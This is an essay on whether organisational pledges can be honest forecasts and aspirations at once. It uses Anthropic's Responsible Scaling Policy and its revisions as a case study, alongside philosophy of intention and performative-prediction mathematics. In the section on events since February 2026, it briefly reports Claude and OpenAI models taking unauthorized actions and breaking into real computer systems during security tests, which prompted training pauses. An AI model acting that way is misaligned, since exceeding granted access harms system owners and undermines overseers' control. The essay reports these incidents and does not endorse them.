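# Can a commitment serve as an honest forecast and an aspiration at once?

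## What a safety pledge says, and the promise to pause AI development

A pledge is any public statement, weak or strong, that an organisation makes about its own future conduct. A government might name the year its last coal plant will close, or an artificial intelligence (AI) company might promise to have certain protections ready before it trains a more dangerous system. Outsiders plan around pledges, as when an official holds off on a rule or an engineer chooses one employer over another. Managers also use pledges to push their own staff, since people find a public target harder to postpone than a private one. These uses can conflict. A target high enough to stretch an organisation may be well above what its managers expect to reach, in which case outsiders are planning around something the managers do not believe will happen.

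Philosophers, economists and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether one statement can be both an honest forecast and an aspiration. Some think a pledge is a forecast that helps to make itself true, while others think that committing to something is not predicting it. Some want organisations to put forecasts, promises and hopes in separate sentences, some think a pledge is honest only if something binds the pledger, and some defend ambitious pledges even when failure is likely. The dispute has mattered in practice since 2023, when the AI company Anthropic pledged to stop building more powerful systems under certain conditions. It withdrew most of that pledge in February 2026.

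### One sentence, three readings

Take the sentence "We will have safeguard X before we train model Y."

A forecast states how likely something is, and people judge it by whether it matches what happens. Read as a forecast, the sentence states which of two future events the company believes will come first. A forecaster who gives 80% should be wrong one time in five, so a single miss does not discredit the forecast. It is dishonest, however, if the company does not expect to succeed. If its engineers put the chance of having X in time at 30% and the company announces "we will" without qualification, it has misreported its own belief.

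A commitment gives others a right to performance, or ensures that the pledger loses something by not performing. Read as a commitment, the pledge entitles anyone who relied on it to complain if the company trains Y first, and it is dishonest if the company does not intend to keep it. The wording lets the company keep the pledge either by building X quickly or by holding Y back, and it can nearly always hold Y back. So the 30% estimate that undermines the forecast need not undermine the commitment if the company is prepared to wait, though a private decision to train Y on schedule regardless would.

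An aspiration is a stated aim that the speaker wants to reach but does not necessarily expect to reach. A company can honestly say "we will have X before Y" as an aspiration even if the odds are poor and it is unwilling to delay Y, as long as it wants X and is working towards it. But hardly anyone hears that sentence as a hope. If the company knows that employees or officials take it for a promise, and doesn't correct them because their belief is useful, it deceives them even though it has said nothing it privately thinks false. Forecasts and commitments can also deceive in this way. A company may expect to succeed and intend to keep its pledge, yet know that its audience thinks the pledge much firmer than it is, perhaps because few people have noticed the clause that lets the company rewrite it.

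Each of these tests concerns what the speaker believed, intended or knew, so a later failure to keep the pledge does not settle any of them. A company can promise in good faith and then change its mind. Doing so may wrong the people who relied on the promise, but the wrong would be breaking a promise, not lying. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's pledge confuses the question of whether the company lied with the question of whether it wronged people by breaking a promise.

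### The pledge of September 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers how it manages catastrophic risk from its Claude models. In a post announcing the third version, Anthropic (2026) described the original as based on if-then commitments, which are pledges to take a specified measure, or to stop, once an AI system shows a specified capability. The policy grouped the measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the milder set of safeguards, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable models, meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and skill from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

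In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that by adopting the scheme "we commit to pause the scaling" of new models, hold back their release, or both, if its ability to scale outran its ability to meet the safety requirements for the relevant level. Scaling here means training larger and more capable models. Anthropic also made a narrower commitment of the same kind: "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models."

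Anthropic kept the power to change all this. Its board could approve revisions after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in who sits on the board. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic might also loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. The October 2024 version contained a plainer escape clause, meaning a stated condition under which a commitment lapses or may be relaxed. If a rival reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and helped to devise such policies, had recommended similar flexibility in 2023, on the condition that a developer using it tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

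An escape clause specifies which event would release the company from its pledge, so a listener can guess how likely that event is. If the company instead has a general power to revise the pledge, the listener can only guess what the company will think in the future.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, logs all the changes made in 2024 and 2025, which were modest. Version 2.0, of 15 October 2024, lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue affirmatively that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It also reclassified a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own from a trigger for stricter safeguards to a checkpoint for further study. In the same month, the company acknowledged some lapses, which the policy's web page still lists (Anthropic, 2026).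 One round of evaluations had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal and concluded, among other things, that the policy needed more flexibility.

Version 2.1, billed as a minor update in March 2025, dropped Anthropic's commitment to define each level's evaluations before building models of the level below because, it said, dangerous capabilities do not arrive in tidy groups. The pledge to define ASL-4 evaluations before building ASL-3 models was therefore gone before Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said the dangers it had in view did not call for that protection.

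A careful reader could see that these edits changed the requirements but not the promise to pause. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### What staff and outsiders took the pledge to mean

Within weeks of the first version's release, people who followed AI safety were publicly arguing about whether it committed Anthropic to anything. In October 2023, one critic argued that it set no real conditions for a pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and pointed to the sentence about pausing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, sided with the critic. He argued that the ASL-3 security requirements were a checklist of things Anthropic already planned to do and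 could do, so he could not see how they would ever make the company pause. Hubinger thought there was a reasonable chance that these requirements alone would force a pause.

Both men were reading the same text and differed largely in their forecasts. Another defender of the policy argued that a developer never has to pause if it gets its safeguards ready early enough, and that the threat of a pause makes it hurry. On that account, the pledge could be sincere even if a pause was unlikely. Habryka objected that people who heard "we commit to pause" would take it as something more serious than a to-do list.

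Anthropic employees seem to have made stronger claims in private than the RSP made in writing. Habryka recalls Anthropic staff telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus was tied so that he could not steer for the Sirens. He says they contrasted it with vaguer assurances the company might have given about not pushing AI capabilities forward, and told him to hold Anthropic to it. This account rests on his memory of unrecorded conversations. But Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite of the RSP, has conceded the general point. He wrote in February 2026 that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that he held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

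At least one outside observer had described the problem well before the rewrite. This critic argued that the policy did not strictly require a pause, because Anthropic could always revise it first, and that many employees appeared not to have thought the matter through and expected more caution from the company than was likely. The critic proposed a simple remedy: Anthropic's leaders should tell staff how likely the company was to abandon its RSP commitments if staying competitive required it. That would have paired the commitment with a forecast, but there is no public sign that Anthropic gave one.

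### A market on the pause

Hubinger suggested settling the disagreement with a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen and the price serves as a rough probability. Habryka opened one on Manifold, a site that uses play money, under the question *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them* to stop scaling for a month or longer. An early commenter in the debate put the price at 35% and took this as some evidence that the commitments were more concrete than they looked. The price was 21% in a February 2025 copy of the market page and 11% in an October 2025 copy. Only a few thousand units of play money had changed hands by then, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the downward trend is fairly clear.

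The price is harder to interpret because it depended on the question's detailed terms. The question covered only the security commitments as they stood on one day in October 2023. It was whether Anthropic would delay scaling for at least a month *as a result* of them. Habryka and Hubinger were to agree on the answer, and if they could not, a list of five other people would decide. A trader who asked what would happen if Anthropic replaced the commitments was told that the question would carry over if the new ones were roughly stronger, but would resolve as "No" if the changes were mixed, since the originals would then have turned out not to matter.

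A "Yes" therefore needed several things to go together. In rough terms:

P(pause) = P(commitments survive) × P(security is late, given that they survive) × P(Anthropic waits, given both)

A price of 11% is consistent with a company that is certain to keep its word and 89% likely to have its security ready in time, or with one that is certain to be late and 89% likely to press on or rewrite the rules. Only the last factor, and to some extent the first, bears on whether Anthropic meant what it wrote. The falling price is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, but it is good evidence that by late 2025 people who followed the question closely did not expect to see the pledged pause, whatever the reason. One trader had doubted from the start that a "Yes" would mean much. This trader thought a token stop of a month or two was fairly likely, but gave only about a 5% chance to a pause long enough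 to solve the underlying problems.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists of safeguards for each dangerous capability: those Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and those it believes the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had in effect pledged to meet the more demanding standard by itself, and to pause if it could not. It now said of the industry-wide safeguards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also added regular reports on the risks of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it expressly declined to call hard commitments.

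The stated reason was a collective action problem, in which each party acting alone gets a worse result than all would get by acting together. The danger to society depends on every developer of advanced AI. If one careful developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced AI. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but said it was likely enough to prepare for.

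The announcement also gave reasons based more on experience. Anthropic counted the ASL-3 safeguards as a success because they had proved feasible at reasonable cost and the policy had pushed the company to build better filters against dangerous requests. It was disappointed with the thresholds. Models had come close enough to the one for biological weapons that the company could no longer argue convincingly that risk was low, but it couldn't show that risk was high either, even after an extensive laboratory trial. Governments had moved slowly, and some higher requirements looked impossible for one company to meet alone. According to a RAND report Anthropic cited, protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the upper levels so that compliance was easy, but rejected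 that as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

An appendix to version 3.4 still contains a conditional pledge to delay. Anthropic will hold back development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, the pledge lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. "Highly capable" means, roughly, that AI could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Neither situation covers the case people had worried about since 2023, in which several companies race with poor safeguards.

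### A broken promise or a planned revision?

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe the old policy without qualification as a commitment to pause if the required safeguards were not ready before the next capability level. Most critics start from the same reading. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard safety commitments from any AI company as worthless. He also relays the question of why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic cannot.

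People who said they had relied on the pledge made the charge most pointedly. One wrote that many had made career decisions based on it. This critic said everybody had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, but nobody took "living document" to mean that the if-then structure itself might be dropped. Habryka added that if the commitment had always depended on other companies making similar ones, Anthropic could have written that down. Hubinger maintained that the 2023 text had been clear about the conditions for a pause, and that the company's freedom to change the text was a separate matter. Habryka disagreed that the two were separate. He argued that the condition that counted in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea, and that the policy never stated that condition.

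Karnofsky argues that nobody should have expected otherwise. On the day of the change, he wrote that he had always seen the original RSP as a first attempt and would have argued for a far less ambitious one had he known that people would treat it as sacred. He said that bringing about a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. His earlier piece on if-then commitments includes a sample escape clause for when a developer outside the scheme is close to building something more capable. Critics quote the same piece against him because it also has companies saying they will delay development "if needed" until the safeguards are in place. He also questioned how many people had really built plans on a promise, and said he had seen few specifics. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her, which he has disclosed and some critics have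 raised. He also thinks that the old policy mixed functions that should be separate and that rigid commitments can do harm. Whether he is right about those points doesn't depend on what Anthropic owed anyone in 2026.

Karnofsky is right that the policy allowed revision from the beginning and that anyone could read that provision, so Anthropic did not break its own rules of procedure. This is a weaker defense against the charge that it broke a promise. Someone who says "I'll be there, though I may change my plans" warns the listener that they might not come, but doesn't disclose that the most likely reason is inconvenience. Anthropic's short descriptions of the policy, which are what most people see, also didn't mention that it could be revised.

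The honesty tests don't fully support either camp. No public evidence shows that in 2023 Anthropic's leaders had no intention of pausing. The best evidence about whether they expected to pause comes from the end of the period. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he believed no leading AI company would pause significantly and alone because of such a policy, and that he saw no plausible way to meet the higher security standards in time without a slowdown that might last years. If the company's other leaders shared his view, keeping the old wording would have meant publishing a commitment they neither expected nor intended to keep, and withdrawing it was the honest course.

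It is unclear when they came to share it. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Three months later Anthropic issued version 2.2, which opens with a line about a public commitment not to train or deploy. Anthropic may still have intended to pause in May 2025, since the proposal came from one adviser and was not a company decision. But someone responsible for the policy already thought its central pledge was a mistake, and readers of the new version had no way of knowing that. If Anthropic can be accused of dishonesty as well as of breaking its word, the accusation applies to that year and concerns an impression it left uncorrected rather than a false statement.

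### Since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. In version 3.1, in April, it made explicit that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it. In version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, it reworked the threshold for automated research, which the company says has "proven difficult to operationalize", and limited the fully unredacted risk reports to a group of at least 200 employees. The split between company plans and industry-wide recommendations is unchanged.

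Anthropic did pause some training in the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company halted the riskier parts of one kind of training on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some outside testing. OpenAI had stopped some of its own training for two weeks after a similar breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee interviewed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), welcomed both steps but wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." A pledge is supposed to provide that predictability. The 2023 policy did so on paper, but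 Anthropic has not reported any pause that resulted from it, and no published rule had predicted the 2026 pause.

Meanwhile, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. Some of them argued that the company had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. In November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that the company was not a safe AI lab. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement.

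On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Press accounts differ on what Anthropic has delayed. Nolan wrote that the company had pushed back the model's training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

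Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that carried the news, still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable." One reason he gives is that he believes AI can be built safely, and he adds in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." This is also a pledge to pause, but it has no threshold, test or date, and a change of mind at Anthropic is what would trigger it.

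## The view that a pledge is a forecast that helps to make itself true

People who say "I'll be there at eight" usually mean to be there and expect to be there. Some philosophers think intending and expecting go together because deciding to do something is a way of coming to believe that you will do it. If they are right, a pledge can be an honest forecast and an aspiration at once. The pledger reports what it expects, and the expectation comes true partly because the pledger holds it and has told others. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when such self-fulfilling forecasts can also be accurate.

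### Intending as a kind of believing

In her book *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe considered the sentence "I am going to fail this exam." A student who has hardly studied might say it as an estimate, while one who has decided to fail might say it to announce her plan. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, argue that both students believe they will fail and differ only in their grounds. The unprepared student believes it because of the evidence. The other believes it because she thinks failing is worthwhile (it might impress someone she likes) and because whether she fails is up to her. On this account, an intention is simply a belief held on practical grounds like hers.

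Marušić and Schwenkler take some care to prevent their theory from licensing wishful thinking. They deny that the benefits of believing something are ever a good reason to believe it. A person's belief that they will do something should rest on whether it is worth doing. They also confine the theory to matters that are up to the person, where evidence cannot settle what will happen because the person has yet to decide. They borrow the philosopher David Velleman's distinction between accepting a statement because it fits the facts and accepting it in order to make it true.

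Velleman gave his own version in *Practical Reflection* (1989). A diner who tells the waiter "I'll have the salad" predicts what he will eat, and he will eat it because he said so. If he had said he would have the soup, that would have been correct instead. In his lecture notes on Velleman, *Free Will XV*, Holton points out the odd consequence that a person can be in a position to affirm any of several contradictory statements correctly. But not every self-fulfilling belief is an intention. An insomniac who is sure he won't sleep may lie awake because of that belief, without wanting to. The definition in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Velleman on Intention* therefore covers only self-fulfilling expectations "motivated by a desire for their fulfillment." A chief executive who gloomily tells staff that a safeguard will be late may well cause the delay, but she has not planned it.

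One might object that the diner first orders a salad and then predicts, because he has ordered it, that one will come. Nothing would then support the prediction until he had ordered, and it is hard to see how he could have *known* what he would eat just by expecting it. This is a real problem for Velleman, who thought people act partly in order to know what they are doing. It matters much less for honesty, because the diner believes what he says as he says it, and the waiter learns what the diner will eat.

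A weaker claim than the full theory is enough for pledges. In "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971), Paul Grice argued that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it, whether or not the intention and the belief are the same thing. He imagined a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may not be there because the police might have locked him up by then. His baffled listener replies that he should have said he intended to go if he wasn't in prison, or that he hoped to go. If Grice is right, a company that says "we intend to have this ready by June" while expecting to miss June makes the same mistake.

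Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* lists Michael Bratman and Sarah Paul among the philosophers who hold that a person can intend to do something without believing that they will. Doubt also complicates the theory. A speaker who says "I will go to the store" seems to express both an intention and a belief, but people also say "I will probably go to the store." *Uncertainty and Intention* (2023) uses that sentence to argue against holding both that intending implies believing and that intending commits a person to act. Most organisational pledges are uncertain in this way, so the case for self-fulfilling pledges needs to include probabilities as well as plain beliefs.

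### When an announcement changes the odds

Suppose a company announces that it will have a safeguard ready by a certain date with probability p. The announcement changes how hard its staff work and how much help its partners offer, so once the company has spoken, the true probability is some function of what it said, f(p). The announcement is accurate only if

p = f(p)

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. Velleman's diner is in the ideal position, where f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0, so he can say that he will have the salad or that he won't, and be right either way.

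In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people's reactions could falsify them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in one paper, and Herbert Simon in another, used fixed-point theorems to show that some forecast could remain accurate after people reacted to it. For a single probability, let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the true chance exceeds the announced one. At p = 0 this can't be negative, since no probability is below 0, and at p = 1 it can't be positive, since no probability is above 1. If f is continuous, so that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the true chance jump, then g must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. At that point p = f(p), so the announcement is accurate. With more than two possible outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

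The proof fails if f jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the true chance is one percentage point above the announcement when the announcement is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A team might behave this way if it tried slightly harder when its managers sounded doubtful and coasted when they sounded confident. Any single figure the managers announced would then be wrong by one point.

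An accurate announcement, when one exists, may be much less ambitious than the pledger would like. Suppose people respond gradually to the company's confidence, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only accurate announcement is then 60%, the solution to p = 0.3 + 0.5p. If the company announces 90% instead, the true chance of success rises to 75%, but the pledge overstates it by 15 points. Above 60%, each point added to the chance of success also adds a point of overstatement. More generally, if f is a straight line with slope b, announcing d points more than the accurate figure adds bd points to the chance of success and (1 − b)d points of overstatement. With a slope of 0.8, a company gains four points of success for each point of overstatement, so the temptation to exaggerate is greatest for pledgers whose announcements most affect the outcome.

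Suppose the safeguard needs several teams, and each will put in real effort only if it thinks the project is at least as likely to succeed as to fail. Let f(p), the chance of success after the company announces p, be 0.2 when p is below 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. If the company announces 20%, the teams hold back and the chance is 20%. If it announces 80%, they put in the effort and the chance is 80%. (This f jumps too; continuity guarantees a fixed point, but a function can have one without it.) Both announcements are accurate, so the company can make success more likely by honestly announcing 80%. This is the best case for defenders of self-fulfilling pledges. The pledge can be both aspirational and honest because people's willingness to act depends on what they expect from one another. When people respond gradually, as in the 60% example, the two aims conflict, and calling the pledge self-fulfilling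 doesn't remove the conflict. Even the company that can honestly say 80% would be exaggerating if it said "we will" and people took that to mean certainty.

When several announcements would each prove accurate, listeners have more reason to worry if the speaker doesn't share their interests. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers rely partly on the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Any of three forecasts, 10%, 60% or 90%, would prove accurate once published, so the newspaper could cause a run without publishing an inaccurate forecast.

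### Scoring forecasts that change their own subject

Computer scientists have studied such cases since 2020 under the name performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two properties a predictive model can have. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using the first. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each model is tested on the data that results from its own use. A pledge with p = f(p) is stable but need not be optimal.

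Stable predictions tend to emerge when people keep correcting themselves. Suppose a company in the 60% example first announces 90%, then learns that the true chance was 75%. If it announces 75% next time and keeps correcting itself, its announcements run 90, 75, 67.5, 63.75 and so on down toward 60. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges in this way under certain conditions, including that the data do not change too sharply when the model changes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any learning algorithm whose average regret, the gap between its losses and those of the best fixed choice in hindsight, shrinks to zero. When there are two accurate announcements, the starting point affects which one the company reaches. In the example with the cautious teams, a company that starts at 90% settles at 80%,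 and one that starts at 40% settles at 20%.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy does not have the same effect. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by stating their real belief. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the announced probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. For f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the expected penalty works out at 0.3 − 0.1p, which keeps falling as the announcement rises:

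| Announced chance | True chance | Overstatement | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | none | 0.240 |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5 points | 0.225 |
| 90% | 75% | 15 points | 0.210 |
| 100% | 80% | 20 points | 0.200 |

The company gets its best score by claiming certainty. The expected penalty is the squared error in the announced probability plus q(1 − q), which measures how unpredictable an event with true chance q is. Announcing 100% adds 0.04 to the first term but cuts the second from 0.24 to 0.16, because the exaggerated pledge makes the event easier to predict.

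Other proper scoring rules share the Brier score's problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper scoring rules can encourage experts to manipulate events through their predictions, and designed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule there are situations where only one forecast would be accurate if announced, but a different one scores better. When only two outcomes are possible, a rule can be designed to make the error as small as one likes, provided the designer knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the event. But the stakes under such rules are extremely uneven, so an expert might gain millions for precision near a probability of two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half. With more than two outcomes, no proper rule can keep the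 error arbitrarily small.

A scoring rule can also fail to reward a pledge for serving its purpose. In the example with the cautious teams, announcing 20% and announcing 80% both carry an expected penalty of 0.16, so the company gets no credit for choosing the figure that makes success likely. If the low figure were 10% instead of 20%, announcing it would score better than announcing 80%, with an expected penalty of 0.09.

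*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) suggests forecasting the outcome separately for each response people might make. A forecast of many Covid-19 cases may prompt distancing that prevents them, and a forecast of few may lead people to take fewer precautions, so either forecast can turn out wrong. A forecaster can still accurately predict what will happen with distancing and without it. A company could likewise say that it has an 80% chance of finishing a safeguard on time with forty engineers and a 30% chance with ten. If the announcement affects the result only through the number of engineers, both figures hold whatever the company announces.

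The scoring problem returns in a new form, however, because only one of the conditions comes about. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker picks whichever of two options has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%. An honest forecaster can expect a Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely gives the better option a 20% chance steers the decision-maker to the worse one and cuts the expected penalty to about 0.19. The lie is never caught because nobody tries the better option. Claims about what would happen if one AI company paused alone are hard to check for the same reason, as long as none does. Boeken and colleagues suggest rewarding the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out, or subtracting from the penalty an estimate of how unpredictable the event was. In the table above, subtracting the unpredictability would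 leave a penalty of 0 for announcing 60% and 0.04 for announcing 100%. With the Brier score, though, the estimate needs at least two results under the same conditions, and most pledges produce only one.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a choice between learning, or fitting predictions to the world, and steering, or moving the world towards one's predictions. A pledger wants to steer, but its listeners want an accurate prediction. Insisting on perfect accuracy can greatly lower the chance of success. In Perdomo's example, any single figure the forecaster announces is off by one point. The forecaster can be accurate on average by switching at random between 50% and a slightly higher figure, but the chance of success is then only about half. Announcing 100% would raise it to 99%. Hardly anyone would object to so small a lie when it nearly doubles the chance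 of a good result. A defender of self-fulfilling pledges could reasonably require only that p be *close* to f(p), though the 15-point gap in the 60% example is harder to excuse.

### From a person to a company

A company has to estimate f, whereas the diner knows what will happen if he orders the salad. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues generally assume that forecasters do not know how their predictions will change events. A company that overestimates the effect of its pledge will exaggerate sincerely. Suppose f(p) is really 0.3 + 0.5p, but the company's leaders believe its staff respond more strongly, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.7p. They solve p = 0.3 + 0.7p, get p = 1, and announce that success is certain. They believe this, but the true chance is 80%, so anyone who relies on the pledge will overestimate the chance of success by 20 percentage points. Leaders tend to overrate their influence on their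 staff, and experiments on announced goals give only a rough idea of how large such effects are.

Perdomo proved that a forecaster can learn to make calibrated predictions without knowing f, even if f has jumps, by making many forecasts and correcting for past errors. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of forecasts. A software company that announces delivery dates every month could learn this way, provided its staff and customers go on reacting as they did before. A company that has pledged to pause before training a dangerous model can't test that pledge often enough to learn from its errors.

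The argument also assumes that listeners believe the pledge. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, describes Grunberg and Modigliani's forecast as one that would prove correct *if believed*, and found that outside a narrow set of conditions an accurate one may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies. If the cautious teams respond to several missed pledges by marking down whatever the company announces by 40%, they treat an honest 80% as 48% and hold back, and the chance of success is 20%. To get them past the halfway mark, the company must announce at least 84%, which exaggerates a true chance of 80%. The only accurate announcement left is 20%. Past exaggeration can therefore leave a company unable to raise its chance of success without exaggerating again.

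By late 2025, few of the traders betting on Anthropic's promised pause expected it to happen, so the promise probably did not make a pause more likely by changing what outsiders expected. It might still have worked inside the company by making staff hurry to finish safeguards.

An organisation also has no single mind to form the belief. The chief executive who signs a pledge can decide what orders to give, but she has to estimate from evidence, as an outsider would, whether the engineers will succeed. Her successor may not share her intention. When Anthropic republished its central pledge in May 2025, Karnofsky was already pressing to change it, and it's hard to say whose expectation the text expressed. One answer is that a company's expectations are the assumptions built into its budgets and release schedules. On that test, a company believes its pledge to wait for a safeguard if its launch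 schedule allows time for the wait.

Marušić and Schwenkler's condition that the matter be up to the agent helps with the rest. They argue that evidence of difficulty need not make a person abandon a practical belief, since she can respond by trying harder. Marušić has elsewhere developed this thought into an account of promising that competes with the forecasting view. But trying harder will not always produce a working safeguard by June. If a company's past projects were late seven times in ten, its resolve gives outsiders little reason to expect this one on time. A pledge to have safeguard X before training model Y is easier to defend, since a company that has decided to hold Y back if necessary can honestly forecast that order as nearly certain. The forecast is then about the company's own later decisions, including those it will make when a rival is ahead. Karnofsky, for one, did not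 expect such policies to make any leading AI company pause significantly on its own.

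## The view that committing is not predicting

People promise to stay faithful, give up smoking or get out of debt, knowing how often others have broken the same promise. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, asks whether such promises are irresponsible. Suppose a woman's partner is leaving to fight in a war overseas and she considers promising to wait for him. She knows that people who make this promise often break it. If she therefore doubts that she will wait, her promise seems insincere. If she is sure she will, she seems irrational, because the evidence doesn't support her confidence. Either way she may mislead her partner, who will plan around what she says.

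Marušić thinks a promiser can be both sincere and rational. On his view, as in the belief theory of intention, she believes she will do what she says. But he denies that this belief is a prediction, to be settled by evidence about people like her. If he is right, a company could sincerely pledge to pause AI development even if a well-informed outsider would expect it not to pause.

### Deciding and predicting

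In an interview with Richard Marshall, Marušić said that a person can answer the question "What will I do?" in two ways, like Anscombe's two exam students. She can predict from the evidence, or she can decide based on her reasons for acting. He says she should decide when the matter is up to her. Rioux, in *Hope*, quotes his definition that something is up to us if we will not fail at it as long as we try and go on trying. Resisting temptation meets this test, because someone who gives in chooses to. A smoker who uses the relapse rate to predict whether she will quit is treating her own choice as something that will happen to her. Marušić compares this to what Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith, the denial of one's own freedom. If quitting is worth the effort, she can decide to quit, and her reasons for quitting also make it rational for her to believe that she will.

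She should not ignore the evidence, however. Marušić imagines a marathon that allocates places by lottery. A runner has an 80% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running the race. She can't decide to win the lottery, so she has to make her plan conditional on winning, as in "I'll run if I get a place." It would make no sense to add "and if I run." She should use the 20% chance that she will give up to judge how hard the race will be, not to predict what she will do. She should then consider whether the race is worth the trouble and, if so, train for it.

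A friend booking her a hotel room near the course still faces a 36% chance of wasting the money, since 0.8 × 0.8 is 64%. Marušić answers that people who receive a promise don't normally treat it as evidence. If they trust the promiser, they take her at her word, though he accepts that they need to consider whether she is trustworthy. His answer is plausible between spouses, but an official reading a company's safety policy has no such relationship with the company and is much more like the friend booking the hotel.

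### The case for going by the evidence

Marušić's main opponents are evidentialists, who hold that a belief is rational only if the evidence supports it. One philosopher who reviewed his 2015 book doubted that anyone can take difficulty seriously without thinking about the odds. A gambler who wants to stop can pay to have casinos ban him, which is sensible if he will probably fail otherwise. If he thinks only that stopping will be hard, he might reasonably keep his casino friends and resolve to try harder. Marušić concedes that people sometimes need to view themselves as an observer would to choose such precautions. But once the gambler has estimated his chance of failure, it is hard to see why he should leave the estimate out when he tells his family what to expect.

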